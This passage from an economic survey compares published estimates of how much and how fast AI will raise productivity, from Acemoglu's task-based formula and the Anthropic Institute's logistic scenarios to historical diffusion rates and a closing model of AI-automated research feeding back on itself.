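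Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent is still too high, because the experiments tested tasks with a clear measure of success. He classes about 27 percent of the affected work as hard for AI to learn, such as diagnosing or advising people. For this work he assumes a saving of 7 percent, half the customer-service figure, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, but assuming no saving on the hard tasks would only lower the total to 0.48 percent.

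### How the ten-year window sets the speed

Neither the formula nor the numbers Acemoglu puts into it include a rate of change. GPT-4's ratings have no dates, and the experiments measured what tools could do at the time. Acemoglu describes the 23 percent as the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years, but Aghion and Bunel point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs. Acemoglu's main estimate supports their reading because it leaves out the study's projections of falling costs.

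Acemoglu's only assumption about speed is that the total TFP gain is spread over ten years, which adds about 0.07 percent a year to TFP growth. The same gain would add 0.13 percent a year if firms took five years to make the changes, and 0.03 percent if they took twenty. The four inputs fit either period equally well.

The ten-year window also determines which gains count. Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he considers large effects unlikely within ten years. Marginal Revolution objects that if many gains arrive in years 10 to 15, an estimate that stops at year 10 is misleading, even if it is correct for those ten years. Acemoglu argues that ten years may be too short even for the gains he does count. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms need time to reorganise around a new technology.

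If the cost of AI falls, the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate would grow over time instead of staying at 23 percent. Svanberg and colleagues projected this share after ten years for several rates of cost decline. The last column combines their projections, as reported by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, with Acemoglu's other inputs.

| Yearly fall in the cost of AI | Profitable share after ten years | TFP gain over ten years |
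|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.66% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.87% |
| 22% | about 50% | 1.4% |
| 50% | about 80% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu considers even a 10 percent annual decline aggressive, because the cost of an AI system includes programming and data as well as chips. But the fastest decline in the table raises the gain only to 2.3 percent, so his small estimate depends as much on the affected share and the gain per task as on speed.

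### Larger inputs and gradual adoption

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with other values:

0.57 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.068

Aghion and Bunel's inputs give a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. This is almost ten times Acemoglu's figure because their affected share is three times as large, their diffusion share 2.2 times and their gain per task 1.5 times. When they set all inputs to the lowest and then the highest values they consider reasonable, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

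The affected share makes the most difference. Aghion and Bunel take 60 percent from a study that rated the abilities people use at work instead of individual tasks. That is nearly as high as the 62.4 percent of US workers whom Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive, meaning those in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Korinek and colleagues treat this group's work as the most that AI could affect, and in their fastest scenario the affected share doesn't reach 60 percent by 2030.

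Only the diffusion share depends on a rate. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50 percent because computing costs fall 22 percent a year, according to a 2022 estimate. That is a 1.3-fold improvement a year from hardware, excluding better algorithms. Prices for a fixed level of AI performance have fallen at least fivefold a year, although users also pay for integration and checking, which get cheaper more slowly.

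Aghion and Bunel also assume that firms use AI wherever it is profitable. *Miracle or myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead uses likely adoption rates. It combines them with evidence on which activities AI affects and how much it helps, then traces the gains through industries that buy from one another. Its main estimates are that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth for ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity (output per worker), which rises more because firms also invest more. A later version puts the TFP gain at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract that the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か*.

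The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes gradual adoption over a longer period. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table from an investment firm, lists the group's projection as a cumulative gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, with annual gains peaking at 0.1 to 0.2 points. The first 1.5 points take about ten years and the next 1.5 take twenty, so the average yearly gain falls by about half, which a single annual rate would not show.

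| Estimate | Productivity gain | Period | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66%, or 0.53% with hard tasks | Ten years | The window |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | Ten years | The window, and a 22 percent yearly fall in computing costs |
| OECD, 2024 version | About 2.5–6% | Ten years | The window, and assumed adoption rates |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5%, then 3% | By 2035, then 2055 | A gradual adoption path |

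According to Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), predictions of how much AI will add to labour productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year, depending on the model and its assumptions. Much of the disagreement is about how much work AI affects and how much it helps, rather than how quickly AI improves. Doubling the speed of improvement while keeping Acemoglu's other inputs would still give only about 0.13 percentage points a year.

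### The Anthropic Institute's curves

The logistic curve that Korinek and colleagues assume for the affected share has this formula:

affected share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−κ × (t − midpoint)))

Here t is the date, κ is the slope, and the midpoint is the date when the share reaches half its ceiling. The ceiling is 0.624, the cognitive group's share of employment. The diffusion share follows the same formula with a ceiling of 1.

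The slopes are not estimates from past data. Korinek and colleagues choose one value for mid-2026, called the anchor, and another for the start of 2030, and calculate the slope that connects them. In their middle scenario, which they call substantial change, the affected share rises from 0.14 to 0.30. The calculation uses the ratio of the share to the distance that remains below the ceiling, because on a logistic curve this ratio grows at the constant rate κ:

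mid-2026: 0.14 / (0.624 − 0.14) = 0.289

start of 2030: 0.30 / (0.624 − 0.30) = 0.926

κ = ln(0.926 / 0.289) / 3.5 = 0.33 a year

With a slope of 0.33, the affected share grows about 26 percent a year in mid-2026 and 17 percent at the start of 2030, not 33 percent, because the growth rate falls as the share nears its ceiling. The annual increase still rises, from 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

The paper does the same for the other scenarios and for the diffusion share.

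| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Slope of affected share | | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Slope of diffusion share | | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Share of work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
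| TFP above path without AI | | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above path without AI | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The share of work done with AI is the affected share times the diffusion share. It grows about 1.35-fold a year in the modest scenario, 1.85-fold in the substantial one and 2.4-fold in the extreme one. Training compute grows faster than this, even in the extreme scenario.

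The model does not link these curves to computing power or AI capability. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double more than ten times between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Over the same period, the affected share in the substantial scenario rises by 16 percentage points, or about 1.5 points per doubling. The paper neither states nor tests such a relationship, so an economist who learned that AI was improving twice as fast would not know how to change the slopes.

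### What produces the GDP results

GDP rises more than TFP because automation moves work to machines, which firms have to buy. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP, about 3 points come from TFP and about 5 from the extra capital. AI also speeds up research in the model, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.2 percent by 2030.

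The faster of the three scenarios also assume that AI replaces workers more often and creates fewer new tasks for people, and that displaced workers find it harder to change occupation. The paper's approximate equations for output separate some of these effects. With the modest scenario's values, they put GDP 1.7 percent above the path without AI. Changing only the pace to that of the substantial scenario raises this to about 6 percent. Adding that scenario's rates of automation and new tasks raises it to about 9 percent, slightly more than the full simulation's 8.3. On this calculation, pace accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference.

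Korinek and colleagues say that the modest scenario's effect on GDP is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's estimate. The inputs are almost the same. Both have an affected share of 0.20, the diffusion shares are 0.20 and 0.23, and Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labour cost is 0.31 in logarithms, against 0.30 in the scenario. But Acemoglu's TFP gain takes ten years, while the modest scenario reaches the same gain by the start of 2030. If the scenario's curves continued unchanged to the start of 2034, the gain would be about 2 percent, three times Acemoglu's. The paper stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots and physical work.

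The paper also groups the Penn Wharton projection with forecasts of about 1.5 points of extra labour productivity growth a year, as a benchmark for the substantial scenario. In Apollo Academy's table, however, 1.5 percent is Penn Wharton's total gain by 2035. That total is close to the modest scenario's 1.6 percent but comes about five years later.

### Measured starting points and assumed endpoints

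The 2030 values are assumptions, and the mid-2026 values differ in how directly they come from data.

The ceiling of 0.624 is a measurement from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. The starting affected share of 0.14 is also a measurement, but it uses data from late 2025. If the share was already growing by 3.6 points a year, as in the substantial scenario, the true value in mid-2026 was nearer 0.16. The starting diffusion share of 0.10 is a judgement that draws on a survey, and the starting gains per task are classed as assumptions in the paper's table, based on field trials.

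For 2030, the paper sets the affected share at the low end, the middle and near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The diffusion shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have no comparable source. Korinek and colleagues say only that these shares are below the recent pace of adoption of leading language models and allow for the slower spread of earlier technologies.

The paper fixes the 2030 values by assumption, so better data on today's use of AI would barely change its results for 2030, but would change the slope. Higher current use would imply a lower slope. If the affected share were already 0.20 in mid-2026, reaching 0.30 by 2030 would take a slope of only 0.19. Keeping the slope at 0.33 instead would give an affected share of 0.38 in 2030 and a TFP gain about a quarter larger.

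Anthropic, which published the paper, develops AI and has a commercial interest in what people expect of it. The paper says that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and that the authors used Anthropic's Claude as a research and writing assistant. Two of its benchmarks come from studies of Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote both studies, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying conversations. However, the starting values do not look inflated. They imply that AI had raised TFP by only about 0.3 percent by mid-2026, and the gains per task are far below Anthropic's own estimate from conversations. The extreme scenario calls for more caution because nobody can yet check its 2030 values.

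### What Claude use and firm surveys miss

The affected share of 0.14 comes from a measure called observed exposure. It scores each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly at work. Use counts half as much when Claude assists a person as when Claude does the task. The average is 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in the others, which gives 0.14 for the whole economy.

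This measure leaves out work that people do with other AI assistants and tasks on which they use Claude only a little, which makes the figure too low. The choice of Claude data could also bias it upward, because the occupations in which people use Claude most may not be typical of AI use in general. Korinek and colleagues call the measure a proxy and note that its concentration in cognitive jobs matches broader surveys of AI use.

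A larger problem is that the start and end of the curve measure different things. The 2026 value counts tasks for which people already use Claude, while the 2030 values come from ratings of what AI could do. Those ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, covered the language models of the time and software that people might build on them. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 therefore reflects a gap between use and potential that already existed. The model is supposed to capture this gap in the diffusion share, so the two curves partly measure the same thing.

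The diffusion share draws on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Employees used generative AI in their own tasks at 23 percent of firms, so the question about firm use apparently misses some use by staff. The survey also counts a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with AI the same as one that runs its call centre on it.

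An economic model needs the share of work done with AI rather than the share of firms that use it. Korinek and colleagues set this diffusion share at 0.10 without a formula, reasoning that firms use AI on few tasks and on only some instances of each. If AI were used only in the firms that employ 32 percent of workers, a share of 0.10 would mean that AI does about a third of the affected work in those firms. If AI did a tenth of that work, the diffusion share would be about 0.03, and the slope needed to reach 0.40 by 2030 would be 0.88 instead of 0.51. If it did half, the share would be 0.16 and the slope 0.36. The survey figures in the paper do not show which of these shares is closest to the true one.

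### Why trials show smaller gains than conversations

Korinek and colleagues take their starting gains per task from field trials and data on leading firms, and use values of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which make a worker 35 to 57 percent more productive. They also cite Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who used people's conversations with Claude to estimate a gain of 1.6, which would make the work about five times as fast. In logarithms, the starting gains are about a quarter of that estimate.

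The paper describes the trial figures as "all-in" gains. Researchers in a trial measure how much a worker gets done overall, so the figures reflect the time spent checking the AI's answers and the work the AI doesn't help with. An estimate from a conversation covers a task that someone chose to give to an AI, often because it suits the AI, and can miss work done after the conversation ends.

Either difference could explain the gap. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, which is five times as fast. If the worker then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the total is 42 minutes and the gain is ln(60/42) = 0.36. If instead AI makes someone five times as fast on 37 percent of their working time and does nothing for the rest, the overall gain is 0.35.

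The right estimate for the model depends on why the trial gain is smaller than the conversation estimate. If the difference is time spent checking AI output, the trial gain is the right one, because checking is part of using AI. But if workers in the trials used AI for only part of their work, the trial gain already reflects limited use, and multiplying it by a diffusion share of 0.10 would discount for that twice. With the conversation estimate in place of 0.35, the paper's equation gives a TFP gain of about 0.9 percent in mid-2026 instead of 0.3. It isn't safe to use either figure without knowing how often the workers in each trial used the tool.

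The trials also take time to run and publish, while AI models change quickly. The experiments Acemoglu uses tested tools built on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Aghion and Bunel show that the customer-service gain he enters as 14 percent was the effect in the first month, and that it rose to about 25 percent after three months as staff got used to the tool. Using 25 percent instead raises the average of the three experiments from Acemoglu's figure of about 36 percent to the 40 percent that Aghion and Bunel use.

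Korinek and colleagues assume that the productivity gain from AI increases each year by zero in the modest scenario, 0.028 in the substantial one and 0.10 in the extreme one. The modest scenario therefore assumes that four more years of better AI will not make a worker who uses it any more productive on a given task. In the extreme scenario, the gain reaches 0.80 by 2030, only half of what Tamkin and McCrory estimated from conversations in 2025.

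## When is the rate borrowed from past technologies?

The Anthropic Institute bases its curves on measurements of how people use AI today. Other economists base AI's speed on an older technology, some by loose analogy and others by first measuring how fast earlier machines changed the economy.

### Learning rates in a market for AI-made content

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a market for digital content with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. AI works at 5 percent of a person's cost, but its quality cannot exceed 65 percent of the human maximum. The learning rate is 0.12 for AI's technical skill, such as grammar and structure, 0.025 for its creative skill, and 0.008 for people's ability to retrain. The number of human creators falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60. About 18 percent of the original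 number survive in the long run, mostly by moving from technical to creative work.

For the 0.12, Zhang and Zhang offer "Moore's Law logic" and rapid progress in syntax and logic. For the 0.025, they offer slow progress in genuine innovation. They cite no measurement for either number. They also give no unit beyond the simulation period, whose length in months or years they leave open, and no equation showing what the two rates multiply. (Their one equation with a learning rate describes how quickly creators revise their beliefs about what pays.)

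What the rates imply over ten years therefore depends on how a reader interprets them. If a period is a year, there are at least three possibilities:

| What the rate could mean | Technical, 0.12 | Creative, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill grows by this fraction each year | 3.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| AI closes this fraction of the remaining gap to its ceiling each year | 72% of the gap closed | 22% of the gap closed |
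| Skill rises by this amount each year, where human creative quality is 1 | +1.2 | +0.25 |

The last reading is hard to believe, because Zhang and Zhang's static version of the market already puts AI's technical quality at 0.95. The second fits best with a quality ceiling, but then the rate is unrelated to Moore's law, which describes compound growth without a ceiling. The first resembles Moore's law, but at 12 percent a year skill would double only about every six years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two. To match Moore's law, a period would have to last about four months. The 200 periods would then cover 65 years, and the collapse of human creators would come 13 to 20 years after AI arrived. If a period were a month, technical skill would grow about 800,000-fold in ten years and creative skill 19-fold.

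The ratio between the rates is no better established. In the main text it is 4.8, which Zhang and Zhang round to five. Their appendix lists 0.10 and 0.010 for the main simulation, a ratio of ten, and 0.12 and 0.025 for a smaller simulation of 50 periods. They found the 0.010 with a genetic algorithm, a search program that keeps and recombines the settings that score best. It tried creative rates from 0.005 to 0.05 and favoured settings in which some human creators survive and AI's market share comes close to a target. The rate therefore reflects what is needed for human creators to survive in the simulation. Kydland and Prescott's thermometer is calibrated against known temperatures, but nobody has observed an 18 percent survival rate.

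None of the capability measures described earlier separates technical from creative quality. METR found that AI's time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields but start from different levels. If creative work followed that pattern, AI would be worse at it but would improve at a similar rate, not five or ten times more slowly. Zhang and Zhang call the difference in rates essential for testing whether creators survive by changing their skills, so their finding on that question depends heavily on a ratio that isn't based on a measurement.

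### A constant frontier and a faster-growing stock of capital

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a model of the AI industry by the same two economists, borrows an even more general rate. It assumes that the best available technology, algorithms and hardware together, improves at a constant rate g_A that no firm can influence. Growth theorists have long treated technical progress this way. The theory requires only that g_A be positive, and its main results concern the direction of effects, such as the finding that a leading AI company's model loses value if the company stops improving it.

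How fast the model loses value depends on g_A. Moore's law alone would make g_A about 0.35 a year in logarithms, or a 32-fold gain in ten years. Combining yearly gains of 1.5-fold in hardware price-performance and 2.8-fold in algorithms would make it 1.44, or about a 1.7 million-fold gain in ten years. A company that paused for a year would fall behind the frontier by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Zhang and Zhang do use AI data for another parameter, the ease with which computing power can replace training data. They infer that neither can fully replace the other from measured scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its compute and data.

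Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, start from the measured rate of capital deepening, which is growth in capital per unit of labour. In Australia it averaged 1.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2023. To represent generative AI, they raise the rate to 4, 7 and 10 percent and simulate the economy to mid-2050. The last two columns compare the median result with the 1.8 percent path. Underutilised people have no job or too few hours.

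| Capital deepening a year | Capital per unit of labour after ten years | By mid-2050 | Underutilised people | Disposable income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | | |
| 4% | 1.5-fold | 2.9-fold | +37% | −13% |
| 7% | 2.0-fold | 6.2-fold | +98% | −26% |
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 13-fold | +137% | −32% |

Only the 1.8 percent rate comes from data. Occhipinti and colleagues call the faster rates conservative because even 10 percent raises underutilisation by 23.8 percent by mid-2050, less than the 25 percent of work that researchers at OpenAI and Goldman Sachs estimated AI would affect. In another test they use 11 percent a year because it leads to the replacement of roughly 25 percent of work. They therefore work back from an endpoint to a rate, and the rate depends on the date they choose for the endpoint. The 25 percent estimate has no date, and AI can affect a job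 without eliminating it.

The range is not absurd, though. In the Anthropic Institute's middle scenario, AI makes the capital stock 13.8 percent larger by 2030. If that whole gain came after mid-2026 and employment didn't change, it would lift Australia's 1.8 percent to about 5.6 percent a year. But that figure also comes from assumed curves, and it covers less than four years, while Occhipinti and colleagues apply their rates for 27.

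### Measuring how fast machines improved

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much faster machines improved at their tasks than people did at theirs. Nobody measures this directly, so they infer it from US data on output, labour, capital and incomes, using a task-based model.

They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and call the tasks that hold back output weak links. For each task, capital has one productivity and labour another. A firm that automates a task at exactly the moment when capital becomes cheaper gains nothing at first, because the two costs are equal. It gains afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. This gives:

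TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine growth − labour growth)

Machine growth is the average yearly rise in what capital can do on its own tasks, and labour growth is the same measure for labour. The baseline is labour growth plus any other source of productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline from the productivity of labour in the whole economy. Adjusted for labour's share of income, it rose 2.3 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023. Part of this rise came from concentration. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers are spread over fewer tasks and produce more of each, even if nobody has become any better at the work. The size of this effect is the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, divided by one minus the elasticity:

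baseline ≤ 2.3 − 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) = −0.1 percent a year

TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, and capital received 35 percent of income. The gap in productivity growth between machines and labour is then at least (1.2 + 0.1) / 0.35, or 3.6 points a year using unrounded inputs. It is 3.2 points in agriculture and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. At 3.6 points a year, the productivity of machines rises about 43 percent relative to that of people in ten years. Labour's growth rate is near zero because the official data already remove the effect of better schooling. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today is probably only a little better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate of 1950.

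The result is a lower bound because they assume that firms, on average, first automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had instead first automated tasks that used little labour, concentration would explain less of the rise and the true gap could be smaller.

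The weakest input is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources, list each industry's essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, the gap across industries was at least 5 points a year. They warned that this use of ChatGPT was the weak point of their work and that the numbers would probably change. In the March draft, the gap was at least 3 points a year.

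If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the bound for private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the bound for software turns negative. The elasticity matters less: the bound is 2.2 points with an elasticity of 0.1 and 6.2 points with an elasticity of 0.5.

Their estimate of how much past growth depended on automation has also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts it at around half. In the March draft, freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have removed at least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business by 2023. In computer manufacturing, freezing it in 1987 would have removed 20 percent.

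### From past machines to future AI

To project the gap into the future, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that raises the productivity of both machines and people. Ideas grow 1 percent a year in 2020. Each 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks, a number they chose by introspection, and machines 4.13 percent more productive. The difference reproduces the historical gap of 3.6 percentage points. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas and further improves the machines.

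The model uses two speeds. In the first, AI continues the historical trend in private business. In the second, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in computer manufacturing, which widens the gap from 3.6 points to 9.5.

| | AI like private business | AI like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine growth minus labour growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% a year | about 4% a year |
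| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the cycle in one number, roughly the sum of labour growth and the concentration effect, divided by the economy's initial growth. When this number is below one, the cycle dies down and growth settles at a steady rate. When it is above one, the cycle feeds itself and growth explodes even if the population stays constant. The number is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers.

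The starting speed therefore comes from the historical record, but the modeler still has to decide which part of that record AI resembles. Jones and Tonetti treat their two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of the two. Their fast case also has the US economy growing 4.2 percent a year at the start of the simulation, which does not match its actual growth at that time.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, Jones (2026) raises growth in the fast case from 9.6 to 13 percent and now calls that case "Moore's Law Everywhere". The March numbers were slower than Moore's law. Machines that gain 9.5 points a year on people take about seven years to double their lead, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles in two. The two rates also measure different things, since doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of office work it can do.

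### How quickly earlier technologies spread

Direct records of how quickly people adopted earlier technologies also bear on the diffusion share. In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. Iowa farmers went from planting 10 percent of their corn with hybrid seed to 90 percent in about four years, and farmers elsewhere took longer. Griliches attributed much of the difference to farmers switching faster where the new seed was more profitable.

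Electric motors spread far more slowly. Paul David noted in a 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer that they supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in US factories around 1900 and took two decades to reach about half. A motor could replace a steam engine at once, but the larger gain came from rebuilding factories without a central shaft and belts.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. This lag measures when adoption starts, which shifts the midpoint of the curve in a logistic model, whereas the corn and motor figures measure how steep the curve is.

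A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent rises from 10 to 90 percent in a time equal to 4.39 divided by its slope, so the steepness can be compared with the slopes that Korinek and colleagues assume for AI.

| Technology | Slope a year | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | about 0.15 | 30 |
| AI, modest scenario | 0.23 | 19 |
| AI, substantial scenario | 0.51 | 9 |
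| AI, extreme scenario | 0.74 | 6 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | about 1.0 | 4 |

In all three scenarios, AI spreads faster than the electric motor did but slower than hybrid corn did in Iowa. This range is wide, and we can't tell from history alone where in it AI belongs. Electrifying a factory required much more reorganisation than planting a different seed.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three older inventions to ask how long its effect on growth might last. The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in, and productivity grew faster while it spread. Once every workplace had one, the gain stayed but the extra growth ended. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, kept improving and led to new products and new ways of organising factories, so each round of innovation renewed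 the effect. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. The compound microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for much longer.

Each comparison implies different assumptions in a task-based model. If AI is like the light bulb, the diffusion share rises to its ceiling while the gain per task stays fixed, as the gain does in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. If AI is like the dynamo, the affected share and the gain per task both keep growing. If AI is like the microscope, the model needs an equation in which AI speeds up research, and the speed chosen for that equation can matter more than the other speeds over several decades.

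Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which they consider encouraging for the level of productivity. They do not derive a rate from the comparison. They write that how much AI adds to yearly growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level, and that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically been slow.

### Should the past set the pace?

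Historical rates are attractive mainly because they come from effects on the economy, so they need no mapping from computing power or capability to output. Data on past growth already reflect the time firms needed to reorganise, the tasks machines could not do and the projects that failed. The record is also long. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. He allows that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

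One objection to borrowing a past rate is that AI's inputs, such as training compute, grow much faster than those of earlier machines. Jones and Tonetti can answer that computer chips also improved faster than any earlier machine. The share of US income paid to owners of computers and other information technology rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that its share fell even as firms used far more of it. The same logic limits the gain from perfect AI on a fixed set of tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would add only about 2 percent to output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of half of all paid work would add a little under a fifth.

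Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on Jones's forecasts, accepts this arithmetic but says it will stop applying, because the elasticity no longer matters for labour once people no longer do the scarce tasks. What matters then is how soon robots can do general work. The author expects this around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post also argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early, between 2017 and 2023, to show it.

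The point about dates is fair, since almost all of the evidence predates ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate in private business has been about 2 percent a year since 1950 and has slowed a little since 2000, though in software it has risen substantially. The prediction about robots has much weaker support. It rests on extending METR's trend for computer tasks to physical work, where METR has measured nothing comparable, and on two robotics papers cited as signs that software can make up for clumsy hardware. If the prediction is right, the historical rate is far too slow, but if robots take until the 2040s, Jones's slower forecasts look reasonable.

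Another objection is that software spreads without new machinery. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post by geekway, calls the speed of diffusion a big difference between generative AI and earlier general-purpose technologies. An office worker can start using a chatbot the same afternoon, and US firms have taken up AI quickly. But most of the delay in David's account came from redesigning factories around the motor, and a firm that wants to do more than write letters faster also has to redesign its work around AI. Jones gives the example of the self-driving car, which still isn't everywhere more than 20 years after the 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. His working paper, which has the same title as his slides, adds that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority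 of the weak links.

Griliches's study of hybrid corn offers a way to use history without assuming that AI will spread at the average speed of past inventions. He explained how fast farmers adopted the new seed by how profitable it was. An economist could similarly estimate how much faster adoption becomes as a technology grows more profitable, then apply that relationship to the tasks AI can do today. The estimate would need to use profit after the costs of checking AI's work and reorganising the firm, so a cheap chatbot could spread quickly in one office, as hybrid corn did, and slowly in another, as the dynamo did.

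## Will the rate stay constant?

A measured growth rate is a reliable forecast only while the conditions that produced it last. AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, which could speed up progress. Developers may also become unable to add computing power at the recent pace, which would slow it down. Economists can study both possibilities with one equation for research.

### The law of AI research

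The equation is semi-endogenous and has the same form as GATE's for software. With algorithmic efficiency written as A, it is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

In GATE, R is money, but here it is research effort, which includes people, experiments and the work of AI models. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β has the same role as φ in GATE, and δ sets the scale.

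Under this law, efficiency grows at a constant rate only if effort keeps growing, with λ times the growth rate of effort equal to β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, which GATE puts at 1.25 for software. With a return of one, effort must grow as fast as efficiency.

Effort has grown about that fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Suppose λ and β both equal one, and efficiency triples each year because effort does. If effort then stopped growing, efficiency would rise only 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold.

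Hiring alone cannot sustain this growth. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and tripled their number every year would need 59 million after ten years. An economist who projects a constant rate of algorithmic progress for a decade therefore assumes, often without saying so, that computing power or AI labour will take over from hiring.

### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI. Earlier technologies had similar loops without causing runaway progress. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.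 Even complete automation of research might not produce it, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

The growth rate of efficiency is the amount added each year divided by the amount already there. It rises only if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the yearly addition by more than 1 percent. The gain acts on the addition directly, and also by making AI models more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if:

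a + b × c > 1

Here a is the elasticity of the yearly addition with respect to efficiency, with capability held fixed, and equals 1 − β in the law above. The elasticity of the yearly addition with respect to AI capability is b, and the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is c. Growth accelerates if a + bc is greater than one, stays constant if it equals one, and fades if it is smaller. If a is 0.2, for example, bc must exceed 0.8 for growth to accelerate. Studies of software and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that a is well below one.

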